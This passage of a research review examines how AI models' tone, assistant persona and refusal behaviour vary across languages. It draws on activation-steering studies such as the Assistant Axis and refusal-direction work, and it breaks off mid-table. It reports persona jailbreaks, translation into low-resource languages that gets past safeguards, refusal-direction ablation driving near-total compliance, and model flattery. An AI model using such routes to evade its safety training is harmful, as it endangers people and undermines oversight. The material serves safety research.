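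Ballot questions force a choice, but people also ask models to write about politics at length. For *Clash of Languages* (2026), researchers had 11 models write passages for, against and neutral on 14 political and social topics in 16 languages. They then measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its passages for and against. The language of the prompt affected this position more than the choice of model did, and the models varied across languages in similar ways.

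The language effect in that result is modest in absolute terms, so it conflicts with Piper's result less than it seems to. Differences between passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic made up 88% of the total variance, mostly because the prompts were worded differently. Language, model and topic together account for at most the other 12%.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave models political personas in 14 languages and plotted their answers on a political compass. Changing the language often moved a persona by about 0.5 to 0.8 points, but the overall structure was stable here too. A left-wing libertarian, for example, stayed closer to the libertarian left than to the authoritarian right. The researchers suspect that the models use one political map for all languages, and that translation and word statistics slightly shift positions on it.

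A model that is stable across languages in its default persona may not be stable in other personas. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen 2.5 showed no clear shift between English, Spanish and French when it answered as itself, but it did when it played four of five Argentine political characters. Mistral Large showed clear shifts only when it played no character. A developer who tests only the default assistant could miss changes that appear once a business gives the model another persona.

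### How tone can change while a position holds

Anthropic found that Claude's expressed values vary with language, but Claude gave the same answer across languages to nearly every Swiss ballot question. These findings are compatible because a forced choice records which option the model picks, not how strongly it favours it. A model might agree strongly in English and mildly in Arabic, and a survey would record "agree" both times. The difference could still appear in the emphasis, reassurance or order of points in a free reply. Where the model has no firm view, a small shift could change the answer. This would explain why answers about gender equality hardly change between languages while those about work and leisure do.

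Piper's results fit this account, since the open-ended questions produced more variation than the agree-or-disagree ones. The findings in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) also fit it, since Claude changed its framing but not its positions when users mentioned their own cultural context. Pourdavood compared Claude Sonnet's answers to 55 survey items with data from 90 nations and found that the answers were closest to those from Northern European and English-speaking countries.

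The most direct evidence on manner comes from *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (Baluta, 2026). Baluta, a professional language assessor, sent Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 12 prompts in six European languages, three times each. French replies averaged 266 words and German ones 205. Grammar probably accounts for part of that gap, because one German compound word often corresponds to several French words. Lists appeared in 75% of French replies and 64% of German ones, a difference of only four replies out of 36.

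In all three German runs of a prompt with an ambiguous reference, Claude declined to guess who was meant, but in Spanish it picked an interpretation without saying that it was guessing. Baluta attributes this to German speakers' preference for explicit clarification. It could equally count as a difference in candour, and one prompt is not enough to decide between the two readings.

Piper suggests that the positions may be stable because the model reasons in English. In a chat window, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned about a question in English and then answered in the user's language. Only the wording would then depend on the other language, much as o1 judged the rot13 request after decoding it. However, GPT-4o was almost as consistent, and it doesn't write out its reasoning before answering. It may do something comparable internally. Labat and colleagues cite research suggesting that models represent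 facts in an abstract form and put them into a particular language in later layers, though other researchers dispute how much the languages share.

Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, provide a way to check whether a model writing in Korean is simply playing a Korean speaker. They gave eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, 600 requests for advice about personal relationships. In one condition, the models answered in a language other than English and the researchers translated the replies into English. In the other, the models answered in English while posing as a native speaker of that language.

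The posed speakers' replies contained more positive and friendly words than the other set, but less concrete advice and less attention to the other person's feelings. When they had to choose an action, the posed speakers favoured confrontation more often and redirection, such as seeking a compromise, less often. In one case a user complained that her boyfriend answered all criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's reply in Korean expressed hope that he wouldn't hear the feedback as an attack, while its "native Korean speaker" demanded that he take responsibility. Changing the language therefore has effects that an explicit persona doesn't reproduce, although the persona may partly be an English-language stereotype of Koreans.

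### A fault or a courtesy

Some variation between languages seems polite, since a model that translated English bluntness word for word could sound rude. Baluta found that Claude's Romanian stories used natural imagery typical of Romanian literature, and judged this a real adaptation, not an error. Baluta also criticised Claude for varying too little, because it sometimes used a culturally neutral template where a Romanian reader would expect something specific to Romania.

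Piper argues that models should express the same values in every language. If daughters deserve higher education as much as sons do, a model should say so in Hindi as well as in English, whatever the local opinion. Piper also wants people to share one reality, and fears that models which adapt too much would put speakers of each language in a separate bubble. Critics see this uniformity as a Western bias that developers should correct. *LLMs and Cultural Values* takes no side, on the grounds that variation may bring a model closer to its users' values but also makes it less consistent.

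The values models state in a language mostly don't move clearly towards the views of its speakers, which gives little support to the idea that models are adapting to their users. There is some evidence for adaptation, though. *LLMs show distinct cultural biases in English vs Chinese prompts* (Çelebi, 2025) reports on research by Lu and Zhang in which models valued independence more in English and social harmony more in Chinese. This difference in general orientation could coexist with Piper's finding that specific liberal positions stay the same across languages.

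Tone is harder to judge, because a courteous tone can change the message, as in Anthropic's example of the business plan assessed in Hindi and in Russian. When Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) trained chatbots to sound warmer, accuracy fell by as much as 30%, and the chatbots became 40% more likely to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. The researchers changed the models' training, not the language, so the result doesn't show that Claude is less accurate in Hindi, but it is a reason not to assume that extra warmth is harmless.

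Anthropic hasn't decided how much of the variation between languages it wants. Different conversational norms may justify some of it, but uneven training could also give speakers of some languages worse service. Claude's constitution names values such as warmth, caution and honesty but doesn't specify how they should vary by language. Anthropic didn't choose the present differences, and it doesn't yet know which properties of the training data cause them or what users in each language would prefer. Anthropic suggests interviewing users about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of Claude's decisions, then comparing their answers with the values Claude expressed.

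A more controlled test could use the over-optimistic plan for a village café. Claude would assess the plan many times in Hindi and in Russian, and native speakers of each language would read the replies and estimate the café's chance of success. If both groups gave similar estimates, the extra warmth in Hindi would be a courtesy, but if the Hindi readers were much more optimistic, Claude would be giving them worse advice.

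## The assistant persona measured inside a model in 31 languages

Anthropic's labels describe what Claude's replies express. A warmer reply in Hindi could come from a different state inside the model or just from Hindi norms of politeness, and outsiders can't check which because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights. They can look inside models with public weights. A method from January 2026 measures how close such a model is to its usual assistant persona, and a study from November 2026 applied it in 31 languages. That study covered persona and, in one test, harmful requests, but didn't score tone or expressed values.

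### Finding the assistant's direction

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan, and had a language model write five instructions for each. Each model answered 240 questions under every instruction, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, giving 1,200 replies per role. A judge model marked whether each reply was fully in character. The researchers recorded activations at a middle layer as the model wrote, then averaged them over the tokens of each reply and over the replies to get one vector per role, a list of several thousand numbers.

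For the default state, they asked the same questions with no role or with a neutral instruction, such as to respond as itself. Let $d$ be the average activation in that state and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ the vectors of the roles that the model fully played. The Assistant Axis is the difference

$$a = d - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i.$$

A reply's position on the axis is its projection $\langle h, v\rangle$, where $h$ is the reply's activation and $v$ is the axis scaled to length one. A high value means the model is close to its default, and a low value means it resembles a model playing some other character.

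Lu and colleagues also searched the role vectors for the direction along which they differ most, without specifying which state was the default. In all three models, this direction had characters such as the bard and the ghost at one end and the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant at the other. The default assistant lay almost at the consultant's end. The Assistant Axis points roughly the same way, so it reflects a real division among the personas.

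The Assistant Axis is still only one direction. In Qwen, another seems to run from empathetic roles, such as the caregiver, to blunt ones, such as the hacker, with the default assistant in between. A model might become much warmer by moving along that direction without changing its position on the Assistant Axis. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) accordingly describes a model's disposition as a combination of positions along several directions. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar axis only as a measuring scale, not as the unique direction of the assistant.

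Much of this structure exists before post-training. Gemma's vectors for individual roles were almost identical in its base and post-trained versions. Lu and colleagues also pushed base models towards the assistant's end and had them continue "My job is to". The models then described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, more often and a religious purpose less often. The assistant persona therefore seems to come partly from the helpful people in pre-training text, which differs between languages.

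### What happens when researchers push a model along the axis

Steering a model slightly away from the assistant persona made it more likely to adopt another identity. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen, but after steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Llama adopted human and nonhuman identities about equally often, while Gemma adopted nonhuman ones more often.

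With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to a theatrical, mystical style whatever the prompt, and Qwen sometimes did too. When asked who it was while acting as a judge, Gemma called itself "the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft". The far end of the axis seems to correspond to a manner of speaking as well as a willingness to play roles, and few other experiments with activations provide evidence about manner of speaking.

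Lu and colleagues also steered the models towards the assistant's end and tested them with jailbreaks that assign the model a character likely to help with harmful requests. Without steering, between 65.3% and 88.5% of these jailbreaks succeeded, depending on the model. Steering significantly lowered those rates, mostly because the models offered harmless alternatives and only occasionally because they refused.

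### Drift in ordinary conversation

A model can also move along the axis without steering. Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. The models stayed near their default in coding and writing conversations but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones. A low position on the axis was most likely after messages in which the user confided distress, pressed the model to reflect on its own workings or asked for a particular author's voice.

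The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Practical requests could therefore bring a model back to its usual range. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information and answered unethical questions, then returned to that range after several requests for ordinary explanations. It refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

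The farther a model's first reply lay from the assistant's end of the axis, the more often the model also complied with a harmful request in the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and the demon lie about equally far from the assistant, but only the demon made harmful replies much more common. A low position on the axis therefore shows that the model has left its default persona, but doesn't show whether the new persona is a bad one.

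The reassuring result for coding may not extend to long sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from ten organisations with transcripts of long sessions in which an AI agent wrote software. Some models drifted substantially, mainly in their register and how they described themselves. An exchange of about 78 tokens, placed just before the test question, largely restored the usual register. But the transcripts came from other models' sessions, so the experiment doesn't show how far each model would drift in its own.

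### Capping the drift

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to prevent drift. Their method, *activation capping*, sets a minimum position $\tau$ and changes an activation only if it falls below that minimum:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 10. An activation with a projection of 12 doesn't change, because $\min(2, 0)$ is zero. One with a projection of 7 gets three units of $v$ added, which raises its projection to 10.

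Capping worked best in Qwen when applied to layers 46 to 53 of the model's 64. Capping reduced harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% (roughly 50% in Anthropic's own summary) without lowering the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. It also reduced flattery in a conversation with a simulated user who believed they were awakening the model. Uncapped Qwen told this user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind", while the capped version hedged.

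Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the projections of all their replies, both default and role-playing, which is also roughly the average for default replies. They calibrated everything in English.

### The same axis in 31 languages

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis separately in 31 languages, mainly in Qwen3-32B. They randomly chose 30 roles and 50 questions from the original lists and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol translate them. Qwen then answered the questions in each language, both in each role and without one. As before, a judge model picked out the replies that were fully in character, and the researchers subtracted the role-playing average from the default average.

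The smaller sample did little harm. In English, the new axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the original one. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Yoo and colleagues report only cosines, and the angles below are simply the inverse cosines of their figures, rounded to a degree:

| Axis compared with the English one | Cosine | Angle |
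|---|---|---|
| English, second run | 0.969 | 14° |
| Spanish, the closest | 0.911 | 24° |
| Average of 11 high-resource languages | 0.846 | 32° |
| Average of 10 medium-resource languages | 0.777 | 39° |
| Average of 9 low-resource languages | 0.577 | 55° |
| Swahili, the most distant | 0.378 | 68° |

The average over all 30 languages was 0.743, or about 42°. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to 90° apart, so even the Swahili axis has a good deal in common with the English one.

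Some of the gap is measurement noise. Each axis comes from a limited number of replies, so two runs in the same language never agree perfectly, and noise makes two axes look less alike than they are. The two English runs had a cosine of 0.969 and two Swahili runs had one of 0.886. If the noise in each run is independent, dividing by the square root of the product of these agreements removes its effect:

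$$\frac{0.378}{\sqrt{0.969 \times 0.886}} \approx 0.41.$$

Yoo and colleagues don't make this correction, but it supports their view that sampling noise can't explain the Swahili result, because the corrected angle is about 66°, only two degrees smaller. The correction can't remove errors that both Swahili runs share, though, such as a badly translated role.

### The link with the amount of text

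To estimate how much text each language has, Yoo and colleagues used its share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. They classed a language as high-resource above 1% of pages and as low-resource below 0.1%. Languages with a larger share had axes closer to the English one, and the axes were longer, which means that the default and role-playing states were farther apart. Their default states also lay nearer the assistant's end of the English axis. The correlations appeared in two other models too, though they were weaker in Llama:

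| Correlation of a language's share of web pages with | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| similarity of its axis to the English one | 0.774 | 0.834 | 0.482 |
| length of its axis | 0.904 | 0.835 | 0.529 |
| position of its default state on the English axis | 0.831 | 0.862 | 0.657 |

Several other explanations don't account for the pattern in Qwen. The model stayed fully in character in 82% of its role-playing replies in high-resource languages but only 38% in low-resource ones, so the low-resource axes were computed from fewer replies. Yet the first two correlations hardly changed when Yoo and colleagues used every reply, in character or not. The trends in the default state also remained when they used only the first 96 tokens of each reply, and similarity of vocabulary to English didn't explain the directions once they accounted for the amount of text.

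Tokenization is harder to rule out as an explanation for part of the apparent difference in persona. Text in a low-resource language is split into many small tokens, and averaging over them could blur the result. In a joint analysis, the amount of text still predicted the direction of the axis, but the number of tokens per character predicted it almost as strongly.

Yoo and colleagues suggest that pre-training text may describe assistants differently in each language, which would fit the persona selection model, and that post-training may then add uneven amounts of conversation. They couldn't examine Qwen's training data to find out.

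### All 30 languages fall below the English threshold

Yoo and colleagues then compared each language's default state with Lu and colleagues' threshold for capping. Only English was above it. In the other 30 languages, a cap calibrated on English would change the model's average state even when nobody had asked it to play a role, and the change would be largest in low-resource languages.

The threshold lies roughly at the average English default reply, so English passes by a small margin and any language slightly below it fails. This makes the count of 30 out of 30 less dramatic than it seems. The size of each gap and how it relates to the amount of text are more informative, and both are good reasons to calibrate a cap separately for each language before using it.

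It is less clear whether the model really starts closer to role-playing in a low-resource language. Yoo and colleagues read the low positions this way, and think it could help explain why jailbreaks succeed more often in such languages. But if the assistant's direction in Swahili differs from the English one, an ordinary Swahili assistant will score low on the English axis. Qwen's role-playing also casts some doubt on their reading. A model already partly out of its assistant persona should take on roles more readily, but Qwen did so much less often in low-resource languages, possibly because it writes them too poorly to sustain a character.

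Yoo and colleagues tested their interpretation by measuring how far the model had moved along the English axis from each language's default when it gave a fully harmful reply to a jailbreak. As a fraction of typical activation size, the distance was 0.080 in high-resource languages, 0.072 in medium-resource ones and 0.057 in low-resource ones. They had expected it to be shorter in lower-resource languages.

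But the tilt of the axes could produce the same result. When a movement along an axis at angle $\theta$ to the English one is measured on the English axis, its length is multiplied by $\cos\theta$. The average cosine is 0.577 for low-resource languages and 0.846 for high-resource ones, so the same movement would look about 32% shorter in a low-resource language. The measured distance was 29% shorter. Yoo and colleagues don't draw this comparison, and it is rough because the distance test covered only two high-resource and three low-resource languages. Measuring each movement along the language's own axis would show whether the tilt explains the whole difference.

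### Chinese breaks the pattern

Chinese has one of the largest shares of web pages in the study, but its axis has a cosine of only 0.621 with the English axis, the lowest of any high-resource language. Its average cosine with the other non-English axes is 0.509, while those axes average 0.785 among themselves. The Chinese axis is also the longest of all, and Qwen's default state in Chinese lies closer to the assistant end of the English axis than its default state in any other non-English language. In Chinese, Qwen therefore separates its assistant persona sharply from other characters, but in a different direction than in other languages.

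Qwen models, developed by the Chinese company Alibaba, decline or falsely answer some politically sensitive questions in Chinese even though they have learned the correct answers. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the assistant persona in Chinese is therefore partly defined by obedience to rules. Part of their evidence is that "adherence" ranked among the words most closely associated with the assistant's end of the Chinese axis. This is weak support, because the two words ranked above it were sexual terms in other languages.

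Before any steering, Qwen gave no fully harmful replies in Chinese to the jailbreak in the study. A model can therefore respond better to harmful requests in a language whose axis points well away from the English one, so similarity to English shouldn't serve as a score for how good a language's assistant is.

### One assistant or several

In their abstract, Yoo and colleagues conclude that the model "does not carry a single assistant representation across languages". Later in the paper, they describe the representation as partly shared, which fits their evidence better.

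The axes share recognisable content. The researchers used the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a direction makes a model more likely to produce. The top word for the assistant's direction was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the 31 languages and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four more, with Chinese the only exception. At the opposite end, the Chinese word for "eternal" ranked highly in 27 languages, which recalls the mystical style that Lu and colleagues produced by steering. However, a German word for "erotic" also ranked highly in 28 languages, so these lists need cautious reading.

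Yoo and colleagues also ran a more practical test of whether the English axis works in other languages. They sent Qwen 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages, along with a prompt to play an amoral character. Without steering, Qwen gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of them. Steering towards the assistant's end reduced this to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%. Steering away along each language's own axis produced on average 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than steering away along the English axis. Steering towards the assistant along the language's own axis reduced harmful help slightly more at every strength, but the difference was statistically clear at only one strength, where it was 1.8 points.

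The English axis did nearly as much as the native one to make Qwen safer. It would have had little effect if these languages had unrelated assistants. The 2.1-point gap is small in absolute terms but not trivial beside the total rise of less than seven points from steering away, so the language-specific part of the axis seems to have some effect of its own, at least on harmful requests.

A cosine alone is a poor guide to the size of such effects. *PRISM* (2026) measured directions for software tool use in five languages and three models. Ministral, the model whose directions were most alike across languages, also had the smallest steering effects. The size of the differences between languages also depends on how researchers extract the direction. When Yoo and colleagues contrasted the assistant with just five very different characters, the average cosine with English rose from 0.577 to 0.713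 for low-resource languages and from 0.846 to 0.918 for high-resource ones, which remained closer to English.

Two other problems particularly affect the low-resource results. No native speaker checked the translations, and no human validated the judge models' assessments of replies in any language. Yoo and colleagues also didn't measure how well Qwen performs ordinary tasks in each language, so the weak separation between its personas in Swahili could partly reflect a poor command of the language. Steering, the only test of behaviour, was done only on Qwen.

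It also isn't clear that the assistant persona varies more across languages than anything else in the model does. Earlier work that Yoo and colleagues cite found that directions for other kinds of information also differ more in low-resource languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that refusal directions from Bashkir and Tajik transfer poorly to English. A useful control would be a direction unrelated to character, such as the difference between texts about cooking and texts about law. If that direction also differed by 68° between English and Swahili, the persona result would reflect how the model represents Swahili in general rather than anything specific to the assistant.

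Researchers could test whether users would notice the difference by removing the part of the Swahili axis that points along the English one and steering Qwen along what is left. Swahili readers could then compare the replies for warmth, frankness and formality without knowing which came from the steered model. This test would connect the geometry to the differences in tone that Anthropic found in Claude's replies.

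### Running the measurement on a cipher

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an Assistant Axis for a cipher or an invented language. In the nearest studies of model internals, Li and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests in cipher, and *ICL CIPHERS* tracked the meanings of substituted words.

Repeating the 31-language study in a cipher would avoid two of its weaknesses. A program can encipher the roles and questions exactly, without a translator, and decode the replies so that the judge reads English. *Rashid* describes how to build such material from any well-resourced language with a substitution cipher. But its ciphers are meant to be too hard for the model to undo, and a persona test needs a model that reads and writes the cipher well. Llama 3 8B is a reasonable candidate because, after Li and colleagues taught it their cipher, it did at least as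 well on skill tests in cipher as in plain text.

Researchers would first teach the model the cipher using only harmless examples, so that it doesn't also learn a worse persona, and check that it can answer questions and stay in character in cipher. The same fine-tuned model would then play the 30 roles and answer the 50 questions in both plain English and cipher, and also give default replies in each. Using one model for both keeps the effects of fine-tuning out of the comparison. In the cipher runs, the replies would have to be entirely in cipher, because a model that first writes out the question in English may return to its English state.

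Subtracting the averages gives one axis for plain text and one for cipher, and repeat runs show how much of the angle between them is noise. The model's default state in cipher also needs to be measured on both axes, because a low reading on the plain-text axis alone could mean either that the model had left its assistant persona or that the axis points in a different direction in cipher.

A cipher also breaks text into more tokens, so researchers need to control for this separately. They can feed a model plain words one letter at a time, which produces a similar number of tokens without changing any letters. If the axis turned as far in this condition as in the cipher, the extra tokens would explain the turn.

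The result would help to interpret the behaviour that Li and colleagues observed. If harmful replies rose in cipher while the default state stayed at the assistant's end of both axes, refusal would have failed without a general change of persona. This is possible in principle, because refusal and persona needn't share a direction, and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) measures the refusal direction and the Assistant Axis separately. If the default state moved towards the role-playing end instead, the extra flattery in cipher might be part of a wider change. People would still have to read the decoded replies to judge their tone, because the axis doesn't distinguish a warm assistant from a cold one.

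## Whether refusal and trained traits carry over to other languages

No one has yet built an Assistant Axis for a cipher, so small natural languages are the closest substitute. Llama's internal representations of some of these languages are close to its representations of ciphers, and researchers have tested much more behaviour in these languages than in ciphers. Most of the tests count refusals, but a few cover personality traits or conversational style.

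### Refusals in small and large languages

Deng and colleagues reported in 2024 that models were more likely to give harmful replies in low-resource languages, according to *SomaliBench Eval* (2026). The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a test in which translating harmful requests into such languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages.

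Models newer than GPT-4 (2023) still have the problem. *LSR* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, refused about 90% of 14 harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. That is roughly 13 refusals in English and five in Igala. The drop from English is large enough to take seriously, but the ranking of the four West African languages depends on differences of one or two prompts.

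In large languages the gap is much smaller, and in some it has almost closed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, sent three small models 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. They translated the replies into English and had the guard model WildGuard judge whether each was a refusal. The percentages that were not refusals included:

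| Model | English | Spanish | German | Chinese | Japanese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 25.0 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6 | 8.7 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 22.2 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 56.6 |

Llama refused requests almost as reliably in Spanish and German as in English. It failed to refuse a quarter of the requests in Japanese, which also has plenty of text online, so the amount of text can't be the whole explanation. All three models date from 2024, and the strongest current models may well do better in Japanese.

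The Yoruba figures may overstate the danger because the method behind them counts any reply that isn't a refusal as compliance, even if the model misread the request and answered some other question. A study that scored replies for harmful content would count that reply as safe.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* shows how much misread requests can distort safety scores. When four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters were asked to summarize in English the goals of harmful requests, they recovered 99.2% of the goals from English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% from requests in four lower-resource languages. They also gave fewer harmful answers in those languages, 52.7% compared with 64.3% in English. Counting only refusals could have made the models look less safe outside English, because real refusals made up 70.1% of their harmless answers in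 English but only 23.3% to 60.8% in six other languages. Misreading distorts the scores of closed-weight models less, because real refusals made up 65.6% to 92.2% of their harmless answers, depending on the language.

*LSR* also counts refusals, so Gemini may have failed to refuse some requests because it misunderstood them. But the paper describes a reply in Yoruba that gave tactical advice in response to a harmful request, which a model could hardly do without understanding it.

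### One direction for refusal

Earlier work had found that refusal in English depends largely on a single activation direction. Wang and colleagues tested whether models use the same direction in other languages. For each language $\ell$, they took 128 harmful requests $H_\ell$ and 128 harmless ones $N_\ell$, recorded the activation $h(x)$ at the end of each request, and subtracted the averages:

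$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{|H_\ell|}\sum_{x \in H_\ell} h(x) - \frac{1}{|N_\ell|}\sum_{x \in N_\ell} h(x).$$

For each language, the researchers found a direction in the model's activations linked to refusal. They did this at every layer and kept the direction with the greatest effect on refusal. To test transfer, they removed one language's direction while the model answered requests in another language. If refusal in both languages depends on the same direction, the model should stop refusing.

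Removing the English refusal direction sharply increased compliance in every language where the model had been refusing. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, and compliance usually approached or exceeded 90%. Differences in script and language family hardly mattered. Adding a direction reduced compliance. With the English one, Gemma 2 9B refused every harmful request in most languages, although in Yoruba its compliance fell only from 58% to 28%.

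Models share a refusal direction across languages but still refuse much less in some of them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to models separating harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly outside English. They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when two groups are compact and far apart and close to 0 when they overlap. In Llama, the score was 0.50 for English but 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba.

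That fits the difference between English and the other two languages, but it doesn't explain why Llama refused almost everything in German and very little in Yoruba, even though Yoruba had the higher score. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group but are poorly separated from the harmless ones. A single score that combines compactness and separation therefore predicts refusal poorly.

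Another of their experiments better supports the idea that the model can refuse but often isn't triggered to. They compared the models' activations for harmful requests they had refused with those for harmful requests they hadn't. Shifting the second set of activations towards the first made the models refuse nearly all of the requests they had previously let through. Wang and colleagues place the refusal direction after the point where the model recognises harm. The languages therefore share a way of refusing, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will recognise what it should refuse.

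### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. In October 2026, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with three more. Belarusian is close to Russian, Tajik is close to Persian, and Bashkir is a Turkic language with about 1.1 million native speakers. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse:

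| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The last two columns are hard to read directly, because Qwen was already complying with most requests in Bashkir and Tajik. The replication therefore calculates how much of the remaining room for compliance each removal used up. If $c_0$ is the share of requests not refused before the removal and $c_1$ the share afterwards, the measure is

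$$\Delta = \frac{c_1 - c_0}{1 - c_0}.$$

The English direction scores at least 0.8 on all four languages. The Belarusian direction scores above 0.5 on three of them but only 0.13 on Bashkir. The Bashkir direction scores 0.01 on English. Removing it raised the share of Bashkir requests that Qwen refused from 12.1% to 27.8%.

According to the abstract, directions from strongly misaligned languages such as Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably change refusal in any language tested. But the table shows that removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, a score of 0.63, and its score on English was 0.30. These intermediate values are the best evidence for the paper's other conclusion, that universality is a matter of degree.

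The poor transfer from Bashkir may partly reflect measurement error. Wang and colleagues' method discards harmful requests that the model isn't inclined to refuse, since they reveal little about refusal. This presumably leaves few Bashkir requests to average, which would make the resulting direction noisy. Qwen might still have a refusal direction in Bashkir that the method couldn't measure well.

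The geometry of the directions didn't reliably predict their effects. At layer 30, the layer used for the test, the Bashkir and Tajik directions were both nearly at right angles to the English one. As expected, the Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English, but the Tajik direction raised compliance in English from 4.9% to 33.2%. The Bashkir direction became more similar to the English one around layers 35 to 40, but this didn't make it effective at layer 30.

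Transfer can be uneven outside safety too, which makes it harder to attribute the unevenness to refusal in particular. In *PRISM*, directions for software tool use kept their full effect in other languages in Qwen but only about half in Llama.

The replication covers one model, and no native speakers of the three languages checked the machine translations. Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, so Qwen can produce refusals in both. But a model steered towards refusal may refuse any request, so these figures don't show whether Qwen detected that the requests were harmful.

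### Whether models recognise harm in a small language

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for signs of recognition in the activations of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They covered Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers corrected the translations. Their main measure is the percentage of the English direction that survives in another language:

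$$100 \times \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}}.$$

The result is 100% if harmful and harmless requests differ in language $\ell$ in the same direction and by the same amount as in English. It is lower if the difference is smaller or its direction shifts, and negative if it points the opposite way. In Llama, the result was 6% for Twi, −2% for Hausa, −7% for Amharic and 27% for Swahili. In Mistral and Qwen2.5, no language reached 10%, and even Swahili was negative in both.

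Native speakers also rewrote the requests to suit local culture and idiom. The direction for the rewritten requests nearly matched the one for the literal translations, with cosine similarities from 0.95 to 0.996. Unfamiliar cultural references are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the lost signal.

Oppong and colleagues infer that the models encode the harmful concepts but don't route them to their safety mechanisms. The high cosine similarities don't establish this, because a model that understood neither version might also represent them alike. Asking the models to summarize the requests in English, as the researchers did in the tool study, would have helped test their understanding. The main figures also come from layer 16, and the Bashkir result suggests that the relevant signal can be at a different depth in another language.

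*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) extends Wang and colleagues' data to 23 languages. If the claim in its title is right, models recognise harm in small languages but fail to act on it, much as they could recover the meaning of Arabic in Latin letters without using it. Developers would then need to strengthen the link between recognition and refusal. That won't help if the models can't understand the requests.

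### Personality learned in English

A model may also learn a personality in one language and show it in another. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned ten versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 English dialogues each, making each version high or low in one of five traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness. Subtracting the original weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$ from the fine-tuned weights gives a *personality vector*, $\phi_{\text{trait}}$, which is a change to the model's weights, not an activation direction.

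In English, these vectors changed the model's tone as well as how it described itself. At normal strength, the low-agreeableness version wrote that it was only interested in people who could help it achieve its goal, and at double strength it wrote "you're just a pawn in my game".

To test transfer, Sun and colleagues used Korean and Chinese models that other developers had made from the same Llama model. They calculated the Korean model's own difference from the original, $\phi_{\text{Korean}}$, and combined the two changes:

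$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + 0.6\,\phi_{\text{Korean}} + 1.4\,\phi_{\text{trait}}.$$

The personality change was thus stronger than in the original fine-tuning, and the Korean change was weaker than in the original Korean model. The merged models then answered a personality questionnaire in an interview format, and a GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Sun and colleagues report that the traits moved in the intended direction in both languages. For extraversion, the scores were:

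| Model | Low-extraversion version | Unchanged | High-extraversion version |
|---|---|---|---|
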